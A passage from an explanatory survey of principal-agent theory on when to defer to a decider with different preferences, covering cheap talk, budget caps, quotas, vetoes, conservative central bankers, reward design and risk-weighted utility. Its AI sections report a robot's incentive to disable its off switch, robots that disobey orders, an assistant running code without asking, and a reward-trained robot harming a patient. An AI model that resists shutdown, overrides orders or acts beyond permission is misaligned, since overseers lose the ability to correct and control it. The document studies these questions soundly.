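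The last column comes from *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009), which studies the same model. A mediator hears the engineer in private and makes a recommendation that the mayor is free to reject. The best mediator adds some randomness, which makes the engineer more willing to be truthful and reduces the mayor's loss to *b*(1 − *b*)/3. If the bias is below 1/8, the mayor and engineer can do equally well without a mediator by talking in two stages. But deference with a cap gives the mayor a smaller loss than the best mediator at every bias below 0.5.

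### Why deferring can beat asking

If the engineer decides, he uses everything he knows, but his bias shifts every budget. When he only advises, the mayor corrects for the bias on average but loses most of the detail of what he knows. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that losing this detail usually matters more than the bias, so the principal prefers to delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty.

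In the bridge model, this follows from the formula for advice. If there are at least two ranges, then *N*² − 1 is at least 3, so the second term alone is at least *b*², the loss from full deference. Full deference therefore beats direct advice whenever the advice conveys any information. The ratio between the two losses is greatest when the two parties almost agree. With a bias of 0.01, the engineer's advice can distinguish only seven ranges, and the mayor loses 0.0033 by asking for advice and 0.0001 by deferring.

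Laboratory experiments suggest that real advisers are more candid than theory predicts. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, subjects revealed less as their interests diverged, which fits the theory, but they consistently revealed more than it predicts. Average payoffs were still close to those in the most informative equilibrium.

Advice also works much better if the engineer can prove what he says. Suppose he can show the mayor his inspection data but can't forge it. If he shows her nothing, she can assume the state is 0 and set a budget of 0. He would rather have a budget equal to the state than one of 0, so he shows her the data, and her loss falls to zero. An adviser's ability to supply evidence can therefore matter more than the size of his bias.

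Dessein's result also depends on having many possible acts. Suppose the mayor can only repair the bridge or leave it alone, and the engineer recommends whichever he would choose. If she would want to follow either recommendation, asking gives the same result as deferring. If she would rather reject a recommendation to repair, never repairing the bridge is better for her than deferring. So with only two acts, asking can always do at least as well as deferring.

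The comparison can change again if the decider chooses what to find out. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* considers an expert who can study which act is best for him, which is best for the principal, or some of each. If he will make the decision, he learns only which act is best for him. If he has to persuade the principal, he may do better to gather information that is equally useful to both of them, and asking for his advice can then be better for her than deferring to him.

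### Choosing the limits

In the bridge model, the engineer chooses the cap whenever he wants to spend at least that much, so the best cap is the budget the mayor would choose if she knew only that he wanted to spend at least that much. With a cap of 1 − *b*, he chooses it when the state is between 1 − 2*b* and 1. The midpoint of that range is 1 − *b*, so this cap meets the condition. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the same condition for a wider class of preferences and distributions, and shows that the cap should fall as the bias grows. The mayor doesn't need to set a floor, because the engineer never wants to spend too little.

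It is less obvious that the mayor should leave every budget below the cap open to the engineer. If she forbade budgets between 0.4 and 0.5, an engineer who wanted 0.43 would choose 0.4, which is better for her, but one who wanted 0.47 would choose 0.5, which is worse. If all states are equally likely, these shifts cancel out on average and only add variation, which hurts her when losses are squared.

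Forbidding a middle range can help if lower states are much more common than higher ones, because the engineer then moves down more often than up. For a fixed bias *b*, Ball and Gao's condition for avoiding such gaps is that the probability density must never fall at a proportional rate of 1/*b* or more, so the condition is easier to meet when the bias is small. With a bias of 0.1, the density must never fall fast enough to halve with each 0.07 rise in the state.

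Holmström first proved in 1977 that an interval of permitted acts is best in the bridge model. Melumad and Shibano extended this in 1991 to biases that change with the state. An interval is still best if the bias changes slowly, but if it changes fast enough, the principal should offer only two acts. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek characterised the best set of permitted acts for more general biases and distributions, and showed that it is an interval when preferences are sufficiently aligned. They applied their results to regulating a monopolist that knows more than its regulator. Goltsman and colleagues also proved that no rule that randomises over budgets does better than the cap in the bridge model.

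These results assume that the principal can enforce the limits. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a forum post based partly on conversations with economists, compares limiting a decider's acts to confining an AI system, and notes that the theory assumes confinement works. Such models also rarely include a decider more capable than the principal, and nearly always assume that the principal knows every act open to the decider. A cap on the bridge budget would achieve little if the engineer could move money between accounts without the mayor noticing.

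### Quotas for an unknown bias

To set a good cap, the mayor also has to know roughly how biased the engineer is. A cap of 0.7 is right for a bias of 0.3, but if his bias is really 0.1, her loss is 0.015 with that cap and only 0.010 with no cap. If he wants to spend too little, a cap doesn't help at all.

In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) looked for the best rule for a principal who delegates many similar decisions at once, judging each rule by how well it does under the worst preferences the decider might have. Under some conditions the best rule is a quota. For example, a school that doesn't know whether a teacher is lenient or strict can fix the number of pupils who get each grade. The teacher then does best by giving the higher grades to the better pupils. Frankel calls this "aligned delegation" because every type of decider behaves as if it shared the principal's preferences.

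Suppose the mayor has ten bridges whose repair needs are independent, and gives the engineer ten budgets to assign, 1/11, 2/11 and so on up to 10/11. These are the average needs of the least damaged bridge, the next least damaged and so on. He may want every budget to be higher, but the total is fixed, so he does best by giving the largest budget to the bridge that needs it most. With *n* bridges, the mayor's expected loss per bridge is

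1/(6(*n* + 1)),

whatever the size or direction of his bias. This is 0.015 for ten bridges and 0.0017 for a hundred. For ten bridges, a separate cap on each is better if she knows that the bias is below about 0.14, and the quota is better above that.

The quota works because the bias is the same for every bridge. If the engineer favours the bridge on his own route to work, he can still give it too large a budget. A quota also works poorly when the bridges' needs aren't independent. After a flood that damages every bridge, the engineer would still have to give one of them only 1/11.

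### The power to overrule

Caps and quotas bind the mayor as well as the engineer. If she has unlimited power to overrule him, his choice is only advice. With a bias of 0.1, she can infer from a budget of 0.6 that the state is 0.5, so she would like to cut the budget to 0.5. But if he expects the cut, he will ask for more. At best, her loss then returns to 0.031, compared with 0.010 if she left his choices alone.

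Many principals can't give up the power to overrule a decider. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority In Organizations*, argue that a boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, so organisations can delegate decisions only informally. Reputation can make an informal promise not to overrule credible. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, study a long-lived principal who deals with a series of short-lived deciders. If she cares enough about the future, she has a reason not to overrule today's decider, because later ones might stop revealing what they know.

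A veto is a more limited power. Suppose the mayor can either accept the engineer's proposal or impose a budget of 0.5. A proposal slightly above 0.5 makes her suspect that 0.5 would suit her better, so she rejects it. In one equilibrium with a bias of 0.1, the engineer responds by exaggerating, proposing 0.9 whenever the state is between 0.6 and 0.8. She accepts because, given that range, 0.9 is no worse for her on average than 0.5. The exaggeration raises her overall loss to 0.015, about 50% more than with full deference.

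Dessein found that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme, in which case the veto is useful as insurance. With a veto and a fallback of 0.5, the mayor can never do worse than if she decided alone, whereas fully deferring to an engineer with a bias of 0.3 would leave her worse off. In *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, Marino (2007) argues that Dessein's ranking doesn't hold in another reasonable model of the choice. The case against vetoes therefore depends on details such as the fallback and the range of possible proposals.

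### Off switches and obedient robots

So far the decider has had a known bias and the principal has had less information than the decider. Early work on AI systems that accept human control started from nearly the opposite assumptions. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modeled a robot that aims to satisfy its user's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the user, who knows what the action is worth to her, decide whether to switch it off.

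Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 4 with probability ¾ and −4 with probability ¼. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 3 on average, because a rational human will allow the action only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. This is a version of Good's theorem, with the human's decision as the free observation. By contrast, a robot that takes its objective as given generally has a reason to disable the switch.

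The result is weaker if the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 3 − 4*e*, so the robot should wait only if she errs less than a quarter of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value are normal with mean μ and variance σ², then its gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

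σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*,

where *s* measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's value, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. A robot that is sure of the value has a variance of zero, so it gains nothing by waiting and loses if she might overrule it by mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it less useful. This loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

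A robot can also learn what a person wants from the orders she gives. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from her orders and acts on its estimate. In the paper's model, the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. The more errors she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by sometimes disobeying, although it also learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

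This argument for disobedience assumes that the robot can represent everything the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features to describe her preferences. These robots disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. An objective that omits something the person values creates a similar danger, except that here her orders could have revealed the omission.

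A robot that picks the preferences under which its orders so far would be most likely should nearly always agree with the first order, since almost any sensible order is best under some preferences. Milli and colleagues used this to test whether a robot's model of those preferences is missing something. Their robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked how often its model would have agreed with an order after seeing only that one. If the model disagreed too often, the robot treated the model as incomplete and kept obeying. This improved the results when features were missing from the model and barely worsened them when none were.

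### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the shared goals and the rational human. In its main example, an AI assistant has some code that would delete a user's files. The user knows which operating system version she has, and the assistant knows which kind of code it is. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code, and not running it yields 0.

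| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the code loses 1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. An assistant with exactly the user's goals therefore has a reason to act without asking her in some cases. If it could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make every decision correctly, and the average would be 2.

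Garber and colleagues prove that if either party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can safely make every decision. Between these extremes, giving the human more information doesn't necessarily mean the AI should defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, it should ask about only one of the two kinds of code. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, even though the assistant asks less often. How often an AI asks for permission is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves its user.

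Giving the human more information never lowers the payoff when the two parties coordinate perfectly. But Garber and colleagues show that it can lower the payoff if she judges each request using only her own information and infers nothing from the request itself.

This mistake can make having the power to overrule worse than not having it. Suppose the walker has a housemate who shares her preferences and has a barometer that is right 80% of the time. Deferring to him is worth 6 to her. When he decides to leave the umbrella, his choice should lower her estimate of the chance of rain from 60% to 27%. If she instead sticks to 60% and always insists on taking the umbrella, she gets only 5, the same as if she decided alone.

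The power to overrule him can help her if she knows something he doesn't. Suppose she hears a storm warning that he misses on half of all rainy days, and never on dry ones. If she overrules him only when she hears a warning, she stays dry on the days when she hears one and his barometer would have misled him. This happens on 6% of all days and gains her 5 each time, so her average rises from 6 to 6.3. Before overruling him, she should check whether another act still looks better given that he chose this one.

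Xu applies similar reasoning to rules that require a person to make the final decision after seeing an algorithm's prediction. Such a rule makes decisions strictly worse for some of the people affected, unless the decider shares the principal's preferences exactly or someone's information reveals the state. When the algorithm's evidence is strong, the decider's private knowledge may never change what the principal would want, but the decider's bias can still change the decision.

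## Can a decider with different preferences serve you better than one who shares yours?

So far, misalignment has been a drawback to weigh against what the decider knows, but it may sometimes help the principal. If she would adopt the decider's beliefs on learning them, and her choice of decider affects nothing else, one who shares her preferences always serves her at least as well as one who doesn't. But her choice can also change what other people expect, how hard the decider looks for evidence, or which evidence it looks for. And if the decider makes mistakes, a difference in preferences may offset them.

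### A central banker who dislikes inflation

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does. Workers and employers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation is higher than expected, labour becomes cheaper and employment rises, so a banker who values employment is tempted to create extra inflation. But workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, so society gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

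Suppose employment exceeds its normal level by as much as inflation exceeds expectations, plus a random shock that only the banker sees in time to respond. Society wants zero inflation and employment one point above normal, and its loss is the sum of the squared distances from those two targets. If the banker shares these preferences, inflation averages 1%. At that rate, the harm from slightly more inflation equals the benefit from slightly more employment, so the banker has no reason to push inflation above what people expect. If the banker instead gives inflation three times as much weight as society does, inflation averages a third of a percent. Average employment is the same because people expect the lower inflation.

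The disadvantage is that this stricter banker offsets only a quarter of a shock to employment, while a banker with society's preferences offsets half. The table shows society's expected loss.

| Banker's weight on inflation | Shocks with a standard deviation of 1 | Shocks with a standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 3.61 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 5.00 |

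When shocks are large, a banker who cares only about inflation serves society worse than one who shares its preferences. Rogoff proves that the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite.

A banker with a different bias can serve society even better. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* considers a banker who weighs inflation and employment as society does but aims for lower inflation than society wants. In the example, the best target is −1%. The temptation to boost employment then raises average inflation to zero, and the banker still offsets half of each shock. Society's loss falls to 1.50 with small shocks and 3.00 with large ones.

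That advantage holds only if shocks to employment don't persist. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, also find a case for Rogoff's banker when wage setters learn something about a shock before they sign contracts. The temptation to inflate then varies, and a fixed target can't always cancel it.

Either kind of banker helps only if society can't easily overrule them. Once people have signed their wage contracts, society would prefer more inflation than the banker allows. If people expect society to overrule the banker, they will ask for higher wages again.

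### An adviser with something to prove

A decider may also have to work to learn anything useful. Che and Kartik (2009) show in *Opinions as Incentives* that an adviser who disagrees with the principal about the facts has more reason to gather evidence.

Suppose the mayor and the engineer from the earlier bridge example now both want the budget to match what the bridge needs, but nobody has inspected it yet. Each still loses the square of the difference between the budget and the need, in millions. She expects the bridge to need the usual amount, and he expects it to need 1 million more. Each thinks their own estimate has a standard deviation of 1 million. An inspection's error would also have a standard deviation of 1 million, so each would move halfway from their own estimate to the measured figure.

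Without an inspection, the mayor will set the usual budget, and the engineer expects a loss of 2, made up of 1 from his uncertainty and 1 from what he sees as her mistake. An inspection would halve the loss from uncertainty to 0.5. It would also reduce their disagreement to half a million, which adds a loss of 0.25. He therefore expects to gain 1.25 from an inspection. An engineer who shared her estimate would expect to gain only 0.5.

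If getting a result with probability *p* adds *p*² to the engineer's loss, the like-minded engineer chooses a probability of 0.25 and the one who disagrees with the mayor chooses 0.625. As long as the mayor sees any result, her expected loss is 0.875 with the like-minded engineer and about 0.69 with the other.

If the engineer can hide his results, he will sometimes hide those that would lower the budget. The mayor will then be suspicious when he says he found nothing, which gives him another reason to find evidence. But she also loses the results he hides. Che and Kartik prove that some difference of opinion is still better for her than none, because an engineer who disagrees only slightly hides very little. If his effort were fixed, a like-minded engineer would be best.

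A difference in preferences doesn't have the same effect. Suppose the engineer shares the mayor's estimate but wants to spend 1 million more than the bridge needs. He doesn't expect an inspection to move the budget closer to the one he wants, so he gains only 0.5 from it. Being able to hide results gives him some extra reason to look for them, but hiding them also hurts the mayor. In a numerical example from Che and Kartik, small preference biases made the principal worse off and only large ones helped.

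But a difference in preferences can be useful when there is also a difference of opinion. Suppose the engineer expects the bridge to need 1 million more than the mayor does, but prefers to spend half a million less than a bridge needs. After an inspection, he wants exactly the budget she would set, so he has no reason to hide anything. He still expects to gain 0.75 from an inspection, 50% more than a like-minded engineer would.

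These benefits depend on the mayor keeping the decision. If the engineer set the budget himself, he would spend the extra million without any evidence, and an inspection would be worth only 0.5 to him. The mayor would get his biased budget and no additional effort. Che and Kartik conclude that a principal who delegates the decision should choose someone like-minded, but that she does better to decide herself, with advice from someone who disagrees a little.

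### A decider with a more open mind

In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) find a benefit from different preferences that remains even when the decision is delegated. Suppose a president has to appoint a minister to choose between policies A and B. The right policy is worth 1 to both of them and the wrong one 0. The president thinks A is right with probability 0.7. The minister can investigate, but only he bears the effort.

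Suppose first that the minister can find out which policy is right, but investigating lowers his payoff by 0.4. A minister who shares the president's view expects 0.7 from choosing A without investigating and 0.6 from investigating, so he doesn't investigate. A minister who thinks the policies are equally likely to be right expects only 0.5 without investigating, so he investigates. Appointing the undecided minister raises the president's expected payoff from 0.7 to 1.

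In the main model, the minister also chooses what to look for, at a cost proportional to how much he reduces his uncertainty. He takes more care to avoid mistakes about the policy he thinks is probably right, which may not be the mistakes she most wants to avoid. The table uses a cost of 0.91 per unit of uncertainty removed, measured as entropy with natural logarithms.

| Minister's probability that A is right | Chooses correctly if A is right | Chooses correctly if B is right | President's expected payoff |
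|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 96% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 56% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 56% | 88% | 0.66 |

The best minister favors the same option as the president, but less strongly. Ilinov and colleagues prove that his odds should be the square root of hers, however hard information is to get. Her odds on A are 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1, so his should be about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60. A minister who gives A a probability of 0.4 investigates as much as one who gives it 0.6, but the president would do better choosing A without investigation, which is worth 0.70.

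A difference in preferences can have the same effect. If the minister shares the president's probability of 0.7 but has a taste for B worth about 0.19, he makes the same choices as the best minister. His taste makes the two policies look more evenly matched, so he has more reason to investigate. A bonus for choosing B would also do this, but the president would have to pay it. If the available ministers are too undecided, a taste for A can offset that.

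The president needs to know the minister's opinions and tastes fairly well to benefit from this. The result also depends on every policy being either right or wrong. In that case, she would follow the minister's recommendation even if she kept the final say. If the choice were instead a matter of degree, such as the size of a repair budget, she would want to adjust his choice, and he might investigate differently if he expected her to.

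### Biases that offset mistakes

Suppose a bet wins 1 or loses 1.2, and the true chance of winning is 0.5. The principal expects to lose 0.1, so she should refuse. A decider who shares her utilities but believes the chance is 0.7 expects to gain 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, so he accepts. If he counts losses double, he expects 0.7 − 0.72 = −0.02, so he refuses. Misalignment can help here because the principal would still put the chance at 0.5 after learning his probability.

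Doubling the losses nearly corrects this mistake. He thinks the odds of winning are 7 to 3 when they are really even, so he would choose correctly at any stakes if he multiplied losses by 7/3. With double losses, he still accepts some bad bets, where the possible loss is between 1 and 1.17 times the possible gain.

But the correction does harm if he stops making the mistake. A bet that wins 1 or loses 0.8 with equal chance is worth 0.1 to the principal. While he believes the chance of winning is 0.7, he accepts it, as she would want. If he learns that the chance is 0.5, he values the bet at 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and refuses it, so the better information makes him a worse decider for her.

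A change of task can have the same effect. If he is offered the other side of the bet, he thinks the chance of winning is only 0.3, so he is now too pessimistic. Suppose this side wins 1 or loses 0.4, so it is worth 0.3 to the principal. With her utilities, he would expect 0.02 and accept. Because he counts losses double, he expects −0.26 and refuses.

The principal also has to be fairly sure that the decider's estimate is wrong. If the chance really is 0.7, as he thinks, the original bet is worth 0.34 to her, and she misses it because he dislikes losses. Unless she is at least 77% sure that the chance is really 0.5, she does better with a decider who makes the same estimate but shares her utilities.

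### Goals for limited learners

Early reinforcement learning experiments showed the same kind of benefit when a program was limited in its ability to learn or plan. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated an animal that had to find food and water in a small grid. They wanted it to eat as often as possible. Drinking had no value in itself, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and many led to more eating than the best reward that depended only on hunger.

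All of these better rewards penalised thirst, which taught the animal to drink before it learned that drinking made eating possible. But only a narrow range of penalties helped, and the best was 0.04 on a reward scale from −1 to 1. Stronger penalties could keep the animal so busy drinking that it ate too little.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead a simulated bird could plan as it searched three corridors for worms. Besides rewarding the bird for eating, they tried rewarding it for actions it hadn't taken recently. The extra reward helped most at intermediate planning depths, where it sometimes helped as much as two more steps of planning. It didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all, or one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was far enough to reach any worm.

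In another test, the bird could plan without limit but couldn't see a worm until reaching it. Rewarded only for eating, it ate about once in 116,000 steps, far less often than a bird that moved at random, which ate once in 167. With the best added reward for variety, it ate once in 13 steps. A bird that also tracked where it had already looked ate once in nine steps.

Sorg and colleagues also tested whether a reward that helped in one task would also help in another. In one world, the program couldn't tell which of two positions in a dark room it was in, and in another, a fan blew it backwards. The fault that needed correcting was similar in both, and a reward that penalised going where the program's predictions were poor led it to take a longer but more reliable route. In the windy world, the reward tuned for the dark room gave 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 from the reward tuned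 for the windy world and 0.034 from rewarding only eating.

Finding a reward that also works in new situations is often harder. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards and found evidence of overfitting, or tailoring a reward too closely to the conditions used to develop it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. It can then be cautious in new situations, where following the same reward might lead to behavior she didn't want.

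Choosing a helpful bias also requires a good measure of what the principal wants. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it and revises the reward after seeing the results. One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Selecting rewards by such a benchmark can favour a bias that the principal would reject.

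### Learning with one objective and choosing with another

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that training a program on the principal's exact preferences can make it learn less. Their main example is a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. If missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers often penalise missed cases 99 times as heavily during training. Autor and colleagues instead trained the program to estimate probabilities without the extra weight, then applied the weight to its estimates.

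The second method did better even by the weighted measure. Across five training runs for pneumonia, it reduced the average weighted loss by 7%. The quality of the final classifications, also measured with the weights, rose by about 6%. For two other chest conditions, average classification quality didn't change.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating what a program learns from how it uses that knowledge. With the 99-to-1 weight, the best output is about 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. Because these outputs are so close, the program gains little during training from learning to tell the X-rays apart. Without the weight, it gains more from learning the difference.

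The final decision still has to take the principal's preferences into account. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act on any probability of pneumonia above 1%, however the program was trained. When Autor and colleagues left out the weights on the two kinds of error both during and after training, the program did significantly worse on the weighted measures than one trained with them.

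## What if the decider does not maximise expected utility?

Nearly every decider discussed so far maximises the expectation of some utility function, even when its utilities or beliefs differ from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues assume this too and leave other deciders to future work, though they acknowledge that AI systems built on neural networks may not fit the assumption. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews evidence that people often don't fit it either.

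The principal's test still applies, but total trust no longer guarantees that deferring is safe. That guarantee relied on the decider taking a bet whenever its estimate of the payoff was high enough, and a decider that follows another rule may refuse. The principal therefore has to look at how each rule turns beliefs into choices.

### Extra weight for bad outcomes

Expected utility theory allows for some caution. Thoma, in *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, describes someone who prefers £100 for certain to a 50% chance of £300. If her utility is the square root of the amount, the certain £100 is worth 10 and the gamble only 8.66. This explanation works because an extra pound matters less the more pounds someone has. It works less well for lives. Suppose a self-driving bus can swerve left and save one person for certain, or swerve right for a 50% chance of saving three. Someone who values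 every life equally might still prefer to swerve left, a preference Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule that permits this in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Rank an act's possible outcomes from worst to best, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability of getting *x*ᵢ or better. The act's risk-weighted expected utility is

*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)],

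where *r* is a function that rises from 0 to 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², each improvement on the worst outcome counts for less than its probability. The decider then values a gamble as if it would draw from it twice and receive the worse result. It values the half chance of saving three people at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so it swerves left.

Suppose this decider has to accept or refuse a bet that wins 1 or loses 1. If the chance of winning is *p*, it values the bet at −1 + 2*p*², and accepts only if *p* is above 0.707. A principal who maximises expected utility would accept if *p* is above 0.5. The table shows what deferring is worth to her if the decider sees one of two equally likely signals and she agrees with its probabilities.

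| Chance of winning after the signal | Principal alone | Deferring | Principal with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 or 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

With strong signals, the decider chooses as she would want. With signals of 0.6 or 0.4, it always refuses, which wastes the information but leaves her no worse off. With signals of 0.7 or 0.6, it also always refuses, and she misses out on a bet worth 0.3 that she would have taken by herself.

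In a single bet, this decider is indistinguishable from an expected-utility maximiser who dislikes betting, so Xu's condition about cutoffs applies to it. The two can choose differently when the rest of the gamble changes. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in 1953. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

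No expected-utility maximiser would strictly prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and also strictly prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each case, the riskier option gives up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. If the principal assigns utility 0 to nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million, this exchange raises her expected utility by 0.2 − 0.11 = 0.09 both times. Suppose the decider has the same utilities but maximises risk-weighted expected utility, with the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*². It values the first gamble at 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, just less than the certain million, so it declines. In the second case, it values the chance of $5 million at 0.02 and the chance of $1 million at 0.0121, so it chooses as she would. She therefore can't infer what it will do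 in one decision from its choice in another that looks equivalent to her.

If the decider cares about being paid, the principal can change how she pays it. Suppose she gives it a prize if the bet wins, nothing if the bet loses, and a 50% chance of the prize if it refuses. If the bet has a 60% chance of winning, the decider gets a 60% chance of the prize by accepting and a 50% chance by refusing. Any decider that prefers a higher chance of the prize will accept, whatever its risk weights. Experimental economists have long paid subjects in lottery tickets for this reason, although people don't always respond as the theory predicts.

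### Refusing free information

Risk weights can also make a decider turn down free information. Suppose an even-money bet has a 0.48 chance of winning, and a free test would raise this to 0.8 one time in five and lower it to 0.4 otherwise. Without the test, the principal and the decider would both refuse the bet. If the test raised the chance to 0.8, both would accept, so the principal expects to gain 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 from the test.

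The decider, however, would rather not take the test. Taking it gives a 16% chance of winning, a 4% chance of losing and an 80% chance of refusing the bet. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the decider values this at −1 + 0.96² + 0.16², or about −0.05. The 4% chance of losing subtracts almost 0.08, and the 16% chance of winning adds less than 0.03. Yet if the test had already raised the chance of winning to 0.8, the decider would value the bet at 0.28 and accept. Good's theorem about free information fails because the decider now dislikes a plan that it would later carry out willingly.

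Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that this problem affects deciders who violate the independence axiom. The axiom requires deciders to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them, and Allais's subjects violate it. Buchak argued in 2010 that refusing free evidence can still be rational, because evidence may be misleading and a person who cares especially about bad outcomes may give that possibility extra weight.

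The decider's reluctance to run a test sometimes helps the principal. Suppose the bet has a 0.8 chance of winning, and a test would raise this to 0.9 with probability ⅔ and lower it to 0.6 otherwise. Without the test, the decider accepts the bet, which is worth 0.6 to the principal. With the test, the decider would refuse the bet if the chance fell to 0.6, and the principal's expected payoff would fall to ⅔ × 0.8 = 0.53. The decider values the plan with the test at 0.23 and the bet without it at 0.28, so it declines the test, as the principal would want. A principal who can show the decider test results should do so only if the decider would use them well.

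### When several acts are permissible

Some deciders have no exact probabilities. A weather service might put the chance of rain somewhere between 45% and 85%. On one common rule for such imprecise probabilities, an act is permissible unless another act is better at every probability in the range. Accepting an even-money bet on rain is better than refusing it at 85% but worse at 45%, so both are permissible. The rule doesn't determine which the decider picks, and whether the principal should defer can depend on that choice.

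Suppose the decider gets a clear signal one time in five. After half of these signals, its range for the chance of rain is 90% to 100%, and after the other half it is 0% to 10%. Without a clear signal, its range is 45% to 85%. If the principal learned the decider's range, she would put the chance at 95%, 5% or 70% respectively. Deciding alone, she would put it at 66% and accept every bet, for an expected payoff of 0.32.

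| What the decider does when both acts are permissible | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Accepts the bet | 0.41 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.25 |
| Refuses the bet | 0.09 |
| Returns the decision to the principal | 0.41 |

A decider that compares acts by their worst expected payoff within its range will refuse. Here that is the worst policy for her, although it looks prudent. Returning undecided cases to her works well if she has time to deal with them and knows that the range was wide. She should also find out whether anyone can influence how the decider chooses between permissible acts, because if it takes whichever one a salesman recommends, she has in effect deferred to the salesman.

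A decider's preferences can also be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. A traveller might have no preference between a week in Rome and a week in Oslo, and still have none if Rome comes with an extra £100. If the traveller regarded the two trips as equally good, they would prefer Rome with the extra £100.

The principal's own preferences may have such gaps. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight, and argues that we might hesitate to trust an AI system that never finds such a choice hard. If the student really has no preference, neither choice is worse for him by his own standards, so he loses nothing in the usual sense if the system chooses for him. But the system would settle something he may want to settle himself, and its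 confidence could keep him from noticing that there was a choice to make.

### Rules that forbid certain acts

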